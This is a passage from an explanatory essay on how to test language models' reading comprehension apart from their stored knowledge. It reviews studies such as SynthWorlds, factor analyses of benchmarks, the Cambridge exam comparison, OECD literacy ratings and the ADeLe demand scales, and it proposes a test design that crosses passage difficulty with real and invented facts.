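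A tester can therefore replace particular facts with invented ones and explain unfamiliar background in the passage, but cannot keep general knowledge out of a test. Gu and colleagues accepted this limit in SynthWorlds, where they renamed every city but kept ordinary concepts such as hospitals and grandparents. The boundary between general and specialist knowledge is also unclear, since the rules of baseball are common knowledge in Milwaukee but not in most of the world. The best a tester can do is rely on general knowledge that all the test-takers share. This is probably easier with large language models than with schoolchildren, because all the leading models have been trained on a great deal of text about lakes, cars and baseball.

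### Language and thought in brains and in models

Comprehension and knowledge might be separate abilities in the test-taker even if no test can fully separate them. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns. A person who has it says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", although the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in real situations, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language, including formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning.

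The "Jabberwocky" question tests formal competence, and the lake question also requires functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues place part of meaning in each category, counting the combination of word meanings in a sentence as formal and general knowledge about the things the words refer to as functional.

The distinction comes from research on the brain. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia can still speak but lose their knowledge of the world, and may no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange, even when they see pictures. In brain scans of healthy people, the language areas do not respond to arithmetic or logic. These areas also do not seem to process the structure of a text beyond the clause, and a different network appears to process stories, whether or not they are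 told in words.

This scheme classes both recalling a fact and following a story as parts of functional competence, so it favours reading tests over quizzes less than one might expect. Both kinds of test require some grammar, but most of their difficulty comes from something other than grammar. A grammar test is a better measure of language in the narrow sense than either.

Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of the time, now long out of date, to be close to human level in formal English but uneven in functional competence. In one of their examples, a model wrote "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." They also suggested that models might use language better if, like brains, they had separate machinery for formal and functional competence, whether engineers built it in or it emerged in training.

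Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether five models had developed separate mechanisms for formal and functional tasks. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task alone. One formal task might be to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. To test a possible circuit, researchers replace the activity in the rest of the model with its activity on a different input, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gives the same answer, the circuit is enough for the task.

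The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the models had nothing like the brain's single language network. When the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another, however, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits likewise did better on other functional tasks. The models therefore seem to separate language from thought to some degree. The researchers did not set out to compare recalling a fact with finding it in a text, both of which are functional tasks.

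### Whether the scores fall into separate groups

Factor analysis offers another way to look for separate abilities. It takes the correlations among many tests and estimates a small number of underlying factors that could have produced them. If recall and comprehension are distinct, a model's scores on some recall tests should generally predict its scores on other recall tests better than its scores on reading tests. In people, the influential Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats reading and writing as a separate factor from knowledge of particular subjects.

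*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting text). Together these accounted for 82% of the variation in the scores. There was no separate factor for knowledge. WikiFact, a test of factual recall, had a loading of 0.82 on the comprehension factor, meaning that its scores followed that factor closely. NarrativeQA, whose questions are about a supplied book or film script, had a loading of 0.86. WikiFact scores also had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on Natural Questions, even though the models were given a Wikipedia passage for the latter.

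The sample of models was small, and the three factors did not fit the data well by the usual standards. Burnell and colleagues also analysed only one version of Natural Questions, so they could not compare results on the same questions with and without a text. That comparison would have been more informative than comparing different tests.

The results partly agree with the distinction between formal and functional competence. BLiMP, a test in which a model must prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, grouped with the language modelling tasks and not with the comprehension tasks. However, scores on BLiMP and the language modelling tasks come from the probabilities a model assigns to text, while most of the other tasks require an answer, so the factor they share may reflect this difference in method.

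Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. Following the theory of human abilities, they expected four factors, including one for knowledge and one for reading and writing, but a four-factor model did not produce a usable solution. They instead found a strong general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a weaker one that combined knowledge with reading.

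Three of the tests were meant to measure reading. Two asked questions about passages on European and American history. The third, Winogrande, has a model fill a gap in a short text with one of two options. For example, in "John moved the couch from the garage to the backyard to create space ..." the model should choose "garage" over "backyard." Winogrande had correlations of 0.90 to 0.91 with the three knowledge tests, but only 0.86 and 0.89 with the two history tests. So the reading tests did not correlate more strongly with one another than with the knowledge tests.

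Some of this overlap may come from the tests. A model that knows American history may be able to answer the questions without the passage. The two history tests also had fewer than 50 questions each. Ilić and Gignac explain the combined factor by pointing out that reading relies heavily on background information and vocabulary, which is close to Kintsch's view.

Another explanation is that larger models do better on nearly every test. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, spelling scores would correlate with long-jump distances, because both improve with age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the general factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. Its alternative analysis allows size to influence underlying capabilities, which in turn influence scores. This fitted a large set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor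 analysis did, and it removed the dominant factor. The same problem may affect the earlier studies, since the comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Factor analysis also assumes the tests relate to the factors in the same way for every test-taker. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that research on language models has largely ignored this assumption. The assumption could easily fail if, for instance, some developers train their models to decline to answer when unsure and others train them to guess.

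In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor across ten benchmarks with 156 models. They then gave ten recent models some tests that psychologists use to isolate single abilities. In one, the test-taker searches for tokens hidden in boxes. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with images. In one of the image conditions, GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when it was also given a description in words. Models can therefore show a strong general factor on the usual benchmarks and still have specific weaknesses that those benchmarks do not test.

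Researchers also disagree about which tasks should count as comprehension. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines the large collection of exam questions from which Ilić and Gignac took most of their tests. It uses the rarity of a question's words and the number of names in it to estimate how much the question depends on stored facts, and it separately estimates how many steps of reasoning the question requires. If questions differ in this balance, a single score may mix two abilities. *FAC²E* (2024) classes finding facts in a supplied text as a kind of remembering, alongside recalling facts and using common sense, and reserves "understand" for following a narrative or a whole document. If that is right, a high correlation between WikiFact and questions about a Wikipedia paragraph is unsurprising, because both involve looking up a fact.

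### The same models with and without a text

Studies of hundreds of models can hide differences between individual ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to set out ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. General knowledge is one, and reading and writing is another. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the reading and writing score rose from 6 to 10, while the knowledge score rose only from 8 to 9. Because GPT-5 is at or near the maximum on both, the scale can no longer show much difference between leading systems.

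The FACTS tests by Cheng and colleagues are harder and show larger differences. In these tests, the order of o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus reversed between settings. The table adds two Google models from 2025.

| Model | Closed-book | With search | With a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
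| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was about 46 points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the closed-book part but only 7 points behind with a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with documents than its successor, although it recalled fewer facts. These models do not fit the single scale from worst to best that the factor studies might suggest. They are all large, so size differences may matter less among them than in a sample ranging from tiny to huge models.

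However, the part with a supplied document tests more than comprehension. The model writes a long reply, and judges check whether it meets the request and whether the document supports everything in it. A model that understands the document perfectly can lose marks by adding a true fact from memory. Misreading, such additions or both could explain o3's low score.

With a search tool, a model can answer a SimpleQA question by reading a page instead of remembering the fact, so the quiz becomes largely a reading task. The four models' closed-book scores span 46 points, and their scores with search span 20. The two sets of scores come from different questions, but we would expect the narrower span if search makes up for missing facts.

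Search does not fully make up for gaps in a model's knowledge, because a model finds the right documents more easily when the names are familiar, as GPT-5-mini did in SynthWorlds. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that search can conceal how unreliable a model's own memory is. A model's score when it can search therefore depends on knowledge, reading and search skill, and cannot replace a test of any one of them.

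### Books and other long documents

A long document can supply much of its own background, as the text about the heart does. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues created a test called NoCha by asking readers of 67 recently published novels to write pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. A model receives the whole novel and gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random answers would earn 25%. Because the novels were new, models were unlikely to have read much about them in training.

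People who had read the books got about 97% right, while GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested, got 55.8%. The models did much better when a single sentence settled the matter than when they had to consider the whole book. They also did worse on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds. This fits Kintsch's account, because a reader can use general knowledge to fill gaps in a novel about an ordinary family but has to learn from the book how an invented world works. The comparison is not proof, since the invented worlds may also have made those books harder in other ways.

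*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to two million words, including reports, computer code and long conversations. Some questions ask for a translation from a little-known language and supply reference material on it. This material provides even the vocabulary, so the task is nearly the opposite of a trivia question. Human experts scored 53.7% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%. But the experts had a 15-minute time limit, and nobody can read 100,000 words in that time, so the result does not show that the model understood the texts better than a person who had read them.

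Both sets of results come from models that are now long out of date. Long documents are also imperfect tests of comprehension, because a model may lose track of details across hundreds of pages even if it would have understood each page on its own.

### One ability without the other

Neuropsychologists are most confident that two abilities are separate when each can be impaired without the other. Aphasia can impair language while sparing knowledge of the world, and semantic dementia can do the reverse.

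Models with good reading comprehension but poor factual recall are common. Examples include GPT-5-mini on SynthWorlds and the small models in *OKBench*. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the leading systems of 2025, has a smaller gap between the two abilities.

Some machines that were not language models also held many facts but read poorly. Butler and colleagues excluded one such program, CYRUS, from their reading test. It answered questions from memory about Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, but could not answer questions about a new text. Wolfram|Alpha had precise data about the oceans but misread a simple question about them.

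Among language models, o3 looks most like a case of knowledge without comprehension, but its low score with documents may come partly from adding information they don't contain rather than from misreading them. There is also reason to expect few clear cases. A database can hold facts without any reading ability because people enter them directly, whereas a language model acquires its facts by learning to predict text, and the same training teaches it a good deal about how sentences and stories work.

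Unlike the pupils who knew little about baseball, the models that read well without remembering the facts still had general knowledge of the subject. GPT-5-mini had no facts about the invented people in SynthWorlds, but it still had general knowledge, such as what a birthplace is. These results therefore separate comprehension from knowledge of particular facts, but not from general knowledge. That would require a model that reads well without general knowledge such as what people do in lakes, and none of these studies found one.

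## Grading the difficulty of passages and questions

A reading test always requires some general knowledge, but a tester can keep that requirement constant and make one other thing harder in measured steps. Without such steps, a percentage score doesn't show why a system fails. Suppose three systems each score 70% on the same test. One misses questions about obscure facts, another misreads sentences containing "if" or "unless", and the third fails when an answer takes more than three inferences. If the tester sorts the questions into levels that differ only in how hard the sentences are, the system that misreads "if" will score lower at each harder level, and the other two will score about the same at every level.

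PhantomWiki isolates the difficulty of inference by increasing the number of reasoning steps while keeping its sentences simple. Most graded tests vary several kinds of difficulty together. A harder school exam, for example, usually has rarer words, longer texts and subtler questions.

### School grades for six programs

In 1990 Butler and colleagues at UCLA tried to give computer programs a school grade in reading. They considered eleven programs and dropped four that did not answer questions about a supplied text, and a fifth because the only story it could read, about killing a rabbit with dynamite, was unsuitable for children. From each of the remaining six they took one text and the questions that the program could already answer, for a total of 48 questions.

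The researchers scored 305 papers from students at five schools in southern California. They gave two points for a right answer and one for a partly right answer, using a key based on the answers of 13 adults with college degrees. The students also took a standard reading test, which gave each a grade equivalent, the school grade whose average pupil would have done as well. A grade equivalent of 13 corresponds to the first year of college.

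| Program | Its text | Questions | Program's score | Readers at grades 4–6 | Readers at grade 13 | Program's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM | A boy gets a bicycle by making a threat | 4 | 88% | 62% | 85% | 13 or above |
| JULIP | An argument that new technology creates jobs | 3 | 100% | 40% | 69% | 13 or above |
| BORIS | A man asks an old friend for help with his divorce | 24 | 79% | 67% | 80% | 13 |
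| OpEd | An editorial against restricting imports | 3 | 67% | 18% | 65% | 13 or above |
| SAM | A news report of a car crash | 3 | 100% | 76% | 96% | 13 or above |
| Kind Types | A programmer asks for a raise | 11 | 91% | 81% | 96% | 9 to 10 |

The table shows that a lower raw score can mean a higher rank once difficulty is graded. OpEd got 67% of the points but ranks with college students, because its editorial was hard for everybody. Kind Types got 91% but ranks with pupils of about 15, because nearly everybody could answer questions about the raise.

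Together the programs earned 81 of the 96 points. The sixth-graders averaged 69.30, the eighth-graders 72.39 and the eleventh-graders 81.49, so the machines of 1990 seem to have read about as well as pupils of 16 or 17. (The eleventh-graders were also an unusually strong group, from honors English classes.)

The comparison is badly misleading. Every student was tested on six unfamiliar texts, but each program was scored on a single text that its programmers had picked to show what it could do. JULIP could not read any other text or answer any other questions, so it would have scored zero on the remaining five. The researchers did not run the programs themselves and relied on the answers the programmers reported. JULIP's grade equivalent of 13 rests on three questions about one paragraph, whereas a student with that grade equivalent can read thousands of texts at that level. Butler and colleagues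 warn that the total of 81 is not the score of any single system.

Some students also lost points for reasons that had little to do with understanding the text. Two of the questions about the bicycle ask for the "consequences" of what a boy did, and many sixth- and eighth-graders did not know the word. Some students wrote joke answers towards the end. When asked what will happen as computers eliminate jobs, many answered that computers would take everyone's job, although the passage implies that more jobs will appear. These students may have let a prior belief override the text, like the language models that kept to their stored facts when given altered passages.

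The researchers also graded the programs by type of question, which is better than giving a single grade. On questions that depended on knowledge of the world, BORIS scored below readers in grades 7 to 9, and Kind Types scored below even those in grades 4 to 6. But these results rest on two questions for BORIS and one for Kind Types, so few that the separate grades are of little use. Kind Types was asked why John and his manager reviewed his accomplishments. It answered that John had asked for a raise, which seems sensible but earned only one point out of two.

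### Readability formulas

The cheapest way to grade a passage is to count its words and syllables. The Flesch-Kincaid formula converts the counts into an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word gets 5.85 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 8.0, so an average eighth-grader should be able to read it.

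Long sentences and long words often go with difficult writing, but they don't cause all of the difficulty. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives "Ford pardoned Nixon" and "Nixon pardoned Ford" the same grade, and shuffling the words of a sentence doesn't change its grade. The formula can even give a harder sentence a lower grade. "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights" has six words and ten syllables, which gives a grade of 6.4. "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" adds two short words, which lowers the grade to 5.2, yet the language models that Basmov and colleagues tested did far worse on sentences with "might have".

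Butler and colleagues looked for a better measure of difficulty than a readability formula. They counted passives, subordinate clauses, omitted words, reversed word order and expressions that refer back to something earlier, since children master many such structures late. This count ranked the six texts differently from the formula. They decided that developing the count was beyond the scope of their study and used the formula, which they conceded is a crude guide.

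In their results, the readability formula only partly predicted how the weakest readers would do. It rated the editorial at grade 17 and the argument about technology at grade 15, and these readers did worst on those two texts. But they got only 62% of the points on the bicycle story, which the formula rated at grade 5, the lowest of the six, and 81% on the story about the raise, which it rated at grade 7. A readable text can therefore come with hard questions, so a tester needs to grade the questions as well as the passage.

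### Estimating difficulty from the answers

Instead of inspecting the text, a tester can let people or machines answer the questions and see which ones they miss. Item response theory, the basis of the CAIMIRA analysis of Quizbowl, does this systematically. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker gets a question right is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply the question separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%.

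A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% probability, or 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), of correctly answering a question with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. If the difficulty is 2, the probability falls to 27%, or 1 / (1 + e). A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the right and wrong answers. Test-takers can then get comparable scores even if they answered different questions.

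The formula also explains why Boyd-Graber and Börschinger want questions that a system has roughly an even chance of answering, which they call "Goldilocks questions". On a question of difficulty 0.5, a system with an ability of 1 has a 62% chance of answering correctly, and a system with an ability of 0 has a 38% chance. On a very easy question, of difficulty −4, their chances are 99.3% and 98.2%, so a tester would need far more questions like this to tell the two systems apart. A pyramidal Quizbowl question is likely to have at least one clue in the useful range of difficulty.

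A difficulty estimate does not show why a question is difficult. A question about an obscure fact and a question about a tangled sentence can both have a difficulty (*b*) of 2. The estimate also depends on who took the test, because a question that most people miss may be easy for a machine that has stored the fact. To learn where the difficulty comes from, a tester has to compare results with and without the passage at each difficulty level.

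### The Cambridge exams with and without the passage

In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023) make such a comparison using 448 four-option questions on 78 texts from Cambridge's English exams for non-native speakers. These exams cover the upper four levels of a European scale of language proficiency, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (near mastery). At least 100 people had answered each question in trials.

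The researchers gave the questions to two versions of ELECTRA, trained on RACE++ with and without the passages. The last column of the table is an estimate of how often the model succeeds by reading. It comes from the formula *s* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*, which gives *u* = (*s* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), with the two accuracies as *s* and *m*. (Correcting both for lucky guesses would give the same *u*.)

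| Level | Questions | Human candidates | Model with passage | Model without passage | Difference in points | Estimated success by reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 115 | 59.0% | 90.4% | 50.4% | 40.0 | 81% |
| B2 | 222 | 60.9% | 73.4% | 48.6% | 24.8 | 48% |
| C1 | 72 | 61.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% | 5.5 | 11% |
| C2 | 39 | 68.6% | 64.1% | 48.7% | 15.4 | 30% |

The human candidates did about equally well at every level because they took exams meant for their own level. The model had the same ability throughout, so its accuracy fell as the exams got harder. It did better than the B1 and B2 candidates and slightly worse than the C1 and C2 candidates. Comparing them level by level is more informative than the model's overall accuracy, which depends on how many questions come from each level.

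Without the passage, the model's accuracy stayed between 48.6% and 51.4% across the exams. It is a problem for the exams that a model can get half the questions right without reading, but the stability of the score matters more. If the harder exams had asked about rarer facts, or had offered wrong options that were more tempting even without the passage, this score should have fallen too. Because it didn't, Liusie and colleagues conclude that the harder exams demand more comprehension.

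The conclusion is sound but limited, because "comprehension" here still covers vocabulary, sentence structure, length and inference, and the flat line doesn't distinguish between them. Readability formulas don't help much. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 8.3 at B1 and 7.9 at B2, so by that measure the B2 texts were no harder, yet the model's accuracy with the passage fell by 17 points from B1 to B2. The formula does separate those two levels from C1 and C2, where the average grades were 11.7 and 10.6. A classifier trained on the passage, question and options together separated B1 from B2, which suggests that some of the extra difficulty lies in the questions.

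At C1, the model answered 41 of 72 questions correctly with the passage and 37 without it, a gain of only 5.5 points. It could get most of its 56.9% without the passage, so that score alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the model understood more than half of the exam. The estimate of 11% is a better description, but it is as rough as the earlier estimate for RACE++.

Four answers could also be luck. The improvement from C1 to C2 is no more reliable, since three fewer right answers at C2 would have removed it. The data show convincingly that the model benefited less from the passage at B2 than at B1, and less again at the C levels, but they don't show which C level was harder.

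Comparisons between separate tests are harder to interpret. Raina and colleagues tested similar systems, also trained on RACE++, on ReClor's graduate-level logic questions. Accuracy with the passage was 48.8%, compared with 86.8% on RACE++, and accuracy without it was 38.0%, compared with 59.1%. ReClor's questions are harder to answer with the passage and harder to guess without it, and the 38-point drop reflects both differences. On the Cambridge exams, a change in how easily the questions can be guessed does not explain the drop, because accuracy without the passage stayed the same.

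ELECTRA is several generations old, and a current model would probably get most of these questions right when given the passage, but the same comparison would still be useful on harder exams.

### Adult literacy levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses item response theory to set the difficulty levels of its adult literacy test. The easiest questions use short texts on familiar subjects and repeat the wording of the answer. The hardest require inference and use one or more longer texts that contain misleading information. The OECD places questions and people on the same 500-point scale, where a person's score is the difficulty at which they have a 67% chance of answering correctly.

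A person in the middle of Level 2 can answer 92% of Level 1 questions, about 67% of Level 2 questions and 26% of Level 3 questions. The odds of success are about 11.5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 0.35 to 1, falling to less than a fifth with each level. Under item response theory, equal steps in difficulty should divide the odds by the same factor, as they nearly do here.

The OECD also used the test to measure AI, but did not run any AI system on it. For its *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, 11 computer scientists judged in 2021 whether the technology of the time could answer each of the 57 literacy questions. They could assume up to a year of adaptation work and a budget of a million dollars. A question counted as solvable if most of those who gave a definite opinion said yes. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* compares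 the results with similar ratings from 2016.

| Question level | Questions | Average adult | AI as rated in 2016 | AI as rated in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and below | 7 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 15 | 68% | 71% | 93% |
| 3 | 23 | 43% | 48% | 68% |
| 4 and 5 | 12 | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| All | 57 | 50% | 55% | 80% |

The overall rise from 55% to 80% was uneven across difficulty levels. The experts thought AI could already answer the easiest questions in 2016, and they saw the largest rise on the hardest ones. They also expected AI to solve every question by 2026.

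A person who gets 68% at Level 3 should do much worse at Levels 4 and 5, but the experts' rating for AI stays about the same. This might mean that what makes a question hard for people affects machines less. It might also be noise, because the experts reached a majority on only 10 of the 12 hardest questions and judged seven of those solvable. When the OECD required a two-thirds majority, only seven questions were left and the share judged solvable rose from 70% to 86%.

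The experts' disagreement is more revealing than their average rating because it reflects a dispute over whether word matching can pass a reading test. Some argued that a machine could answer certain questions by "shallow" processing, such as finding the passage most similar to the question, and they tended to give higher ratings. Others thought that a system able to handle the whole test, and similar questions outside it, would have to interpret what the text means, and they tended to give lower ratings. The difficulty levels could not settle the dispute, because they are based on how many people fail a question, not on what a machine must do to answer it.

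The OECD has since introduced nine broader scales for AI, one of them for language. Their levels run from what AI has already achieved to the full range of human ability. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, language models are at level 3 of 5 on the language scale. The levels summarise results from many benchmarks, so they also fail to separate whatever those benchmarks mix together.

### Rating each demand separately

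A question can be hard in several ways at once, which a single difficulty level cannot express. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate every question on 18 scales, using a method called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". One scale covers verbal comprehension, five cover kinds of knowledge, such as natural science and everyday facts, and others include logic and attention. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A separate percentage records how hard the answer is to guess.

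On scales like these, the question about the slithy toves should get a low rating for every kind of knowledge, and a trivia question about an obscure treaty should get a high rating for knowledge and a low one for comprehension. An ordinary benchmark gives one point for a correct answer to either question.

GPT-4o applied the written rating instructions to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a common answer. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. The people did not always agree before they conferred, so the levels are informed judgements rather than measurements like a word count.

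The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was rated higher, and plotted the model's success at each level. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. (The OECD's 67% rule is stricter, so the same test-taker would get a slightly lower level under it.)

For example, the largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the percentage would fall below 40, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the model's success rate at each level wouldn't change. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, as it would in item response theory. This matters because the set of models changes every few months.

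Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason step by step improved their logic and their ability to pick out relevant information, even in small models that had learned by imitating a larger one, but those small models still scored low on knowledge. A single percentage would not have separated knowledge from these reasoning skills. The researchers also found that many benchmarks require abilities they are not supposed to test or cover only a narrow range of difficulty.

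If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which ones a model will get right. When comparing a question that GPT-4o answered correctly with one it got wrong, a program that used only the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average across all 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, was 84%. It fell to 75% on benchmarks the program had not seen before, which was still better than two programs that used the text of the questions.

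*Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which may be the same measure under a simpler name. Microsoft adds that one model can score above 90% on a reasoning test with low demands and below 15% on a more demanding one. Newspapers could report the first score as proof that the model can reason and the second as proof that it can't.

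The levels don't track difficulty for humans well on comprehension, the scale that matters most here. Each step up was meant to leave about a tenth as many people in the world able to answer a question. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against human results from school tests and other public sources. Each step divided the share of people who succeed by about 5.1 for knowledge, but by about 1 for comprehension (together with expression), so questions at the higher comprehension levels were hardly any harder for people.

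Going up two levels therefore cuts the share of people who can answer a knowledge question by a factor of about 26, but barely reduces the share who can answer a comprehension question. A model with an ability of 4 on both scales would be far more exceptional, by human standards, in knowledge than in comprehension. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some of the comprehension levels down and writing harder questions for the top of the scale.

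Their numbers are provisional. No one has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers used language models to estimate how such a sample would do, based on the results of people who had taken the tests. When they checked this method on groups with known results, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles but by 12 to 16 on an international mathematics and science test. There were also far more easy questions than hard ones. Still, the result is a good reason to test a supposedly harder passage on people before using it to grade machines.

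### A design that crosses three factors

The Cambridge exams vary the difficulty of the language and remove the passage, but they keep real facts. SynthWorlds replaces real names with invented ones and removes the documents, but it keeps the difficulty of the language the same. A tester could vary the difficulty, the names and access to the passage together by writing each item in several versions.

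For the question "Who granted the pardon?", the plain passage is "Ford succeeded Nixon. Ford pardoned Nixon." The demanding passage is "Nixon was the man whom Ford, who had succeeded him, pardoned." It states the same two facts in nearly the same words, but the reader has to untangle one clause inside another. The invented versions replace Ford and Nixon with Tavane and Orlick. The tester also asks each question with no passage, adding only enough context to identify the pardon.

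The scores below are for an imaginary system that finds the answer by reading for 90% of questions on plain passages and 50% on demanding ones. When reading fails, it falls back on memory, which supplies the answer to 40% of questions about real people. The scores exclude lucky guesses.

| Facts | Plain passage | Demanding passage | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 94% | 70% | 40% |
| Invented | 90% | 50% | 0% |

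When the language is difficult, the system's accuracy on invented facts drops from 90% to 50%, which is the cleanest measure of how well it copes with such language. With real facts, accuracy drops only from 94% to 70%, because the system can answer some questions from memory even when it misreads the passage. A tester who used only passages about real facts would underestimate the drop by 16 points.

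When a model is given no passage, the difference between its scores on real and invented facts measures stored knowledge, as a trivia benchmark does. Its score on invented facts should then be zero, or the chance rate in a multiple-choice test. If it is higher, the answers can be guessed from the questions, and the tester should rewrite the questions.

When the system is given a passage, real facts raise its score by 4 points if the text is plain and by 20 if it is demanding. The wider gap on demanding text indicates that the system relies on memory when it can't follow the passage. Easy passages hide this because a system that can nearly always answer by reading seldom needs its memory. By the approximation used earlier for quiz contests, reliably detecting the 4-point gap would take about 250 questions, and the 20-point gap about 30.

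Real systems may not behave like this one. In SynthWorlds, several models did slightly worse with real names when they had all the documents, perhaps because their stored facts interfered with their reading. If that is right, harder text might increase the interference, or it might make memory useful again. The existing results don't show which, because the documents were all about equally easy to read.

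The tester would also have to check that the two passages differ only in their language. Human readers should find the demanding version harder but still be able to answer from it, and raters using the ADeLe scales should score both versions the same for knowledge demands. To test inference instead of grammar, the tester can keep the sentences plain and spread the answer in the demanding version over four facts instead of one.
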